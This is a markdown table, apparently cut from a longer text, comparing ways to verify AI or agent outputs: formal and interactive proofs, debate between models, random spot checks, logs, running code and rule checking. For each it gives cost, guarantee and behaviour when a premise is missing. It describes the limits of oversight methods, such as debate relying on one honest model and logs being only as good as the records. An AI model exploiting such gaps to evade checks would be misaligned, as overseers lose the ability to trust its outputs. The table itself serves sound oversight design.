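| Structured trace | Calculations, constraints and deductions | Translation and model calls | Exact for calculations, if the translation is right | May accept it as an assumption |
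| Formal proof | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | An exact statement and a full proof | Certain, given the premises | Leaves an unproved premise |
| Interactive proof | An exact mathematical claim | A powerful prover and several rounds | As small a risk of error as the verifier wants | Doesn't apply |
| Debate | The step that two models dispute | Two capable models, sometimes many human judgements | Holds if one model is honest | The formal oracle answers anyway |
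| Random spot checks | A sample of the oracle's answers | About 1/ε queries | Holds for robust computations, even with a dishonest prover | Assumes that an answer exists |
| Logs and system records | What the agent did and what changed | Access to the records | Only as good as the records | Undetermined, or counted as a failure |
| Running code | Behavior on the inputs tried | Often minutes per check | A failure can be conclusive, but a pass covers only those inputs | Undetermined if the test can't run |
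| Written rules | Whether the facts satisfy the rules | Translating the rules and extracting the facts | Correct if the rules and facts are | Depends on the system: PRIME tries another route or abstains |
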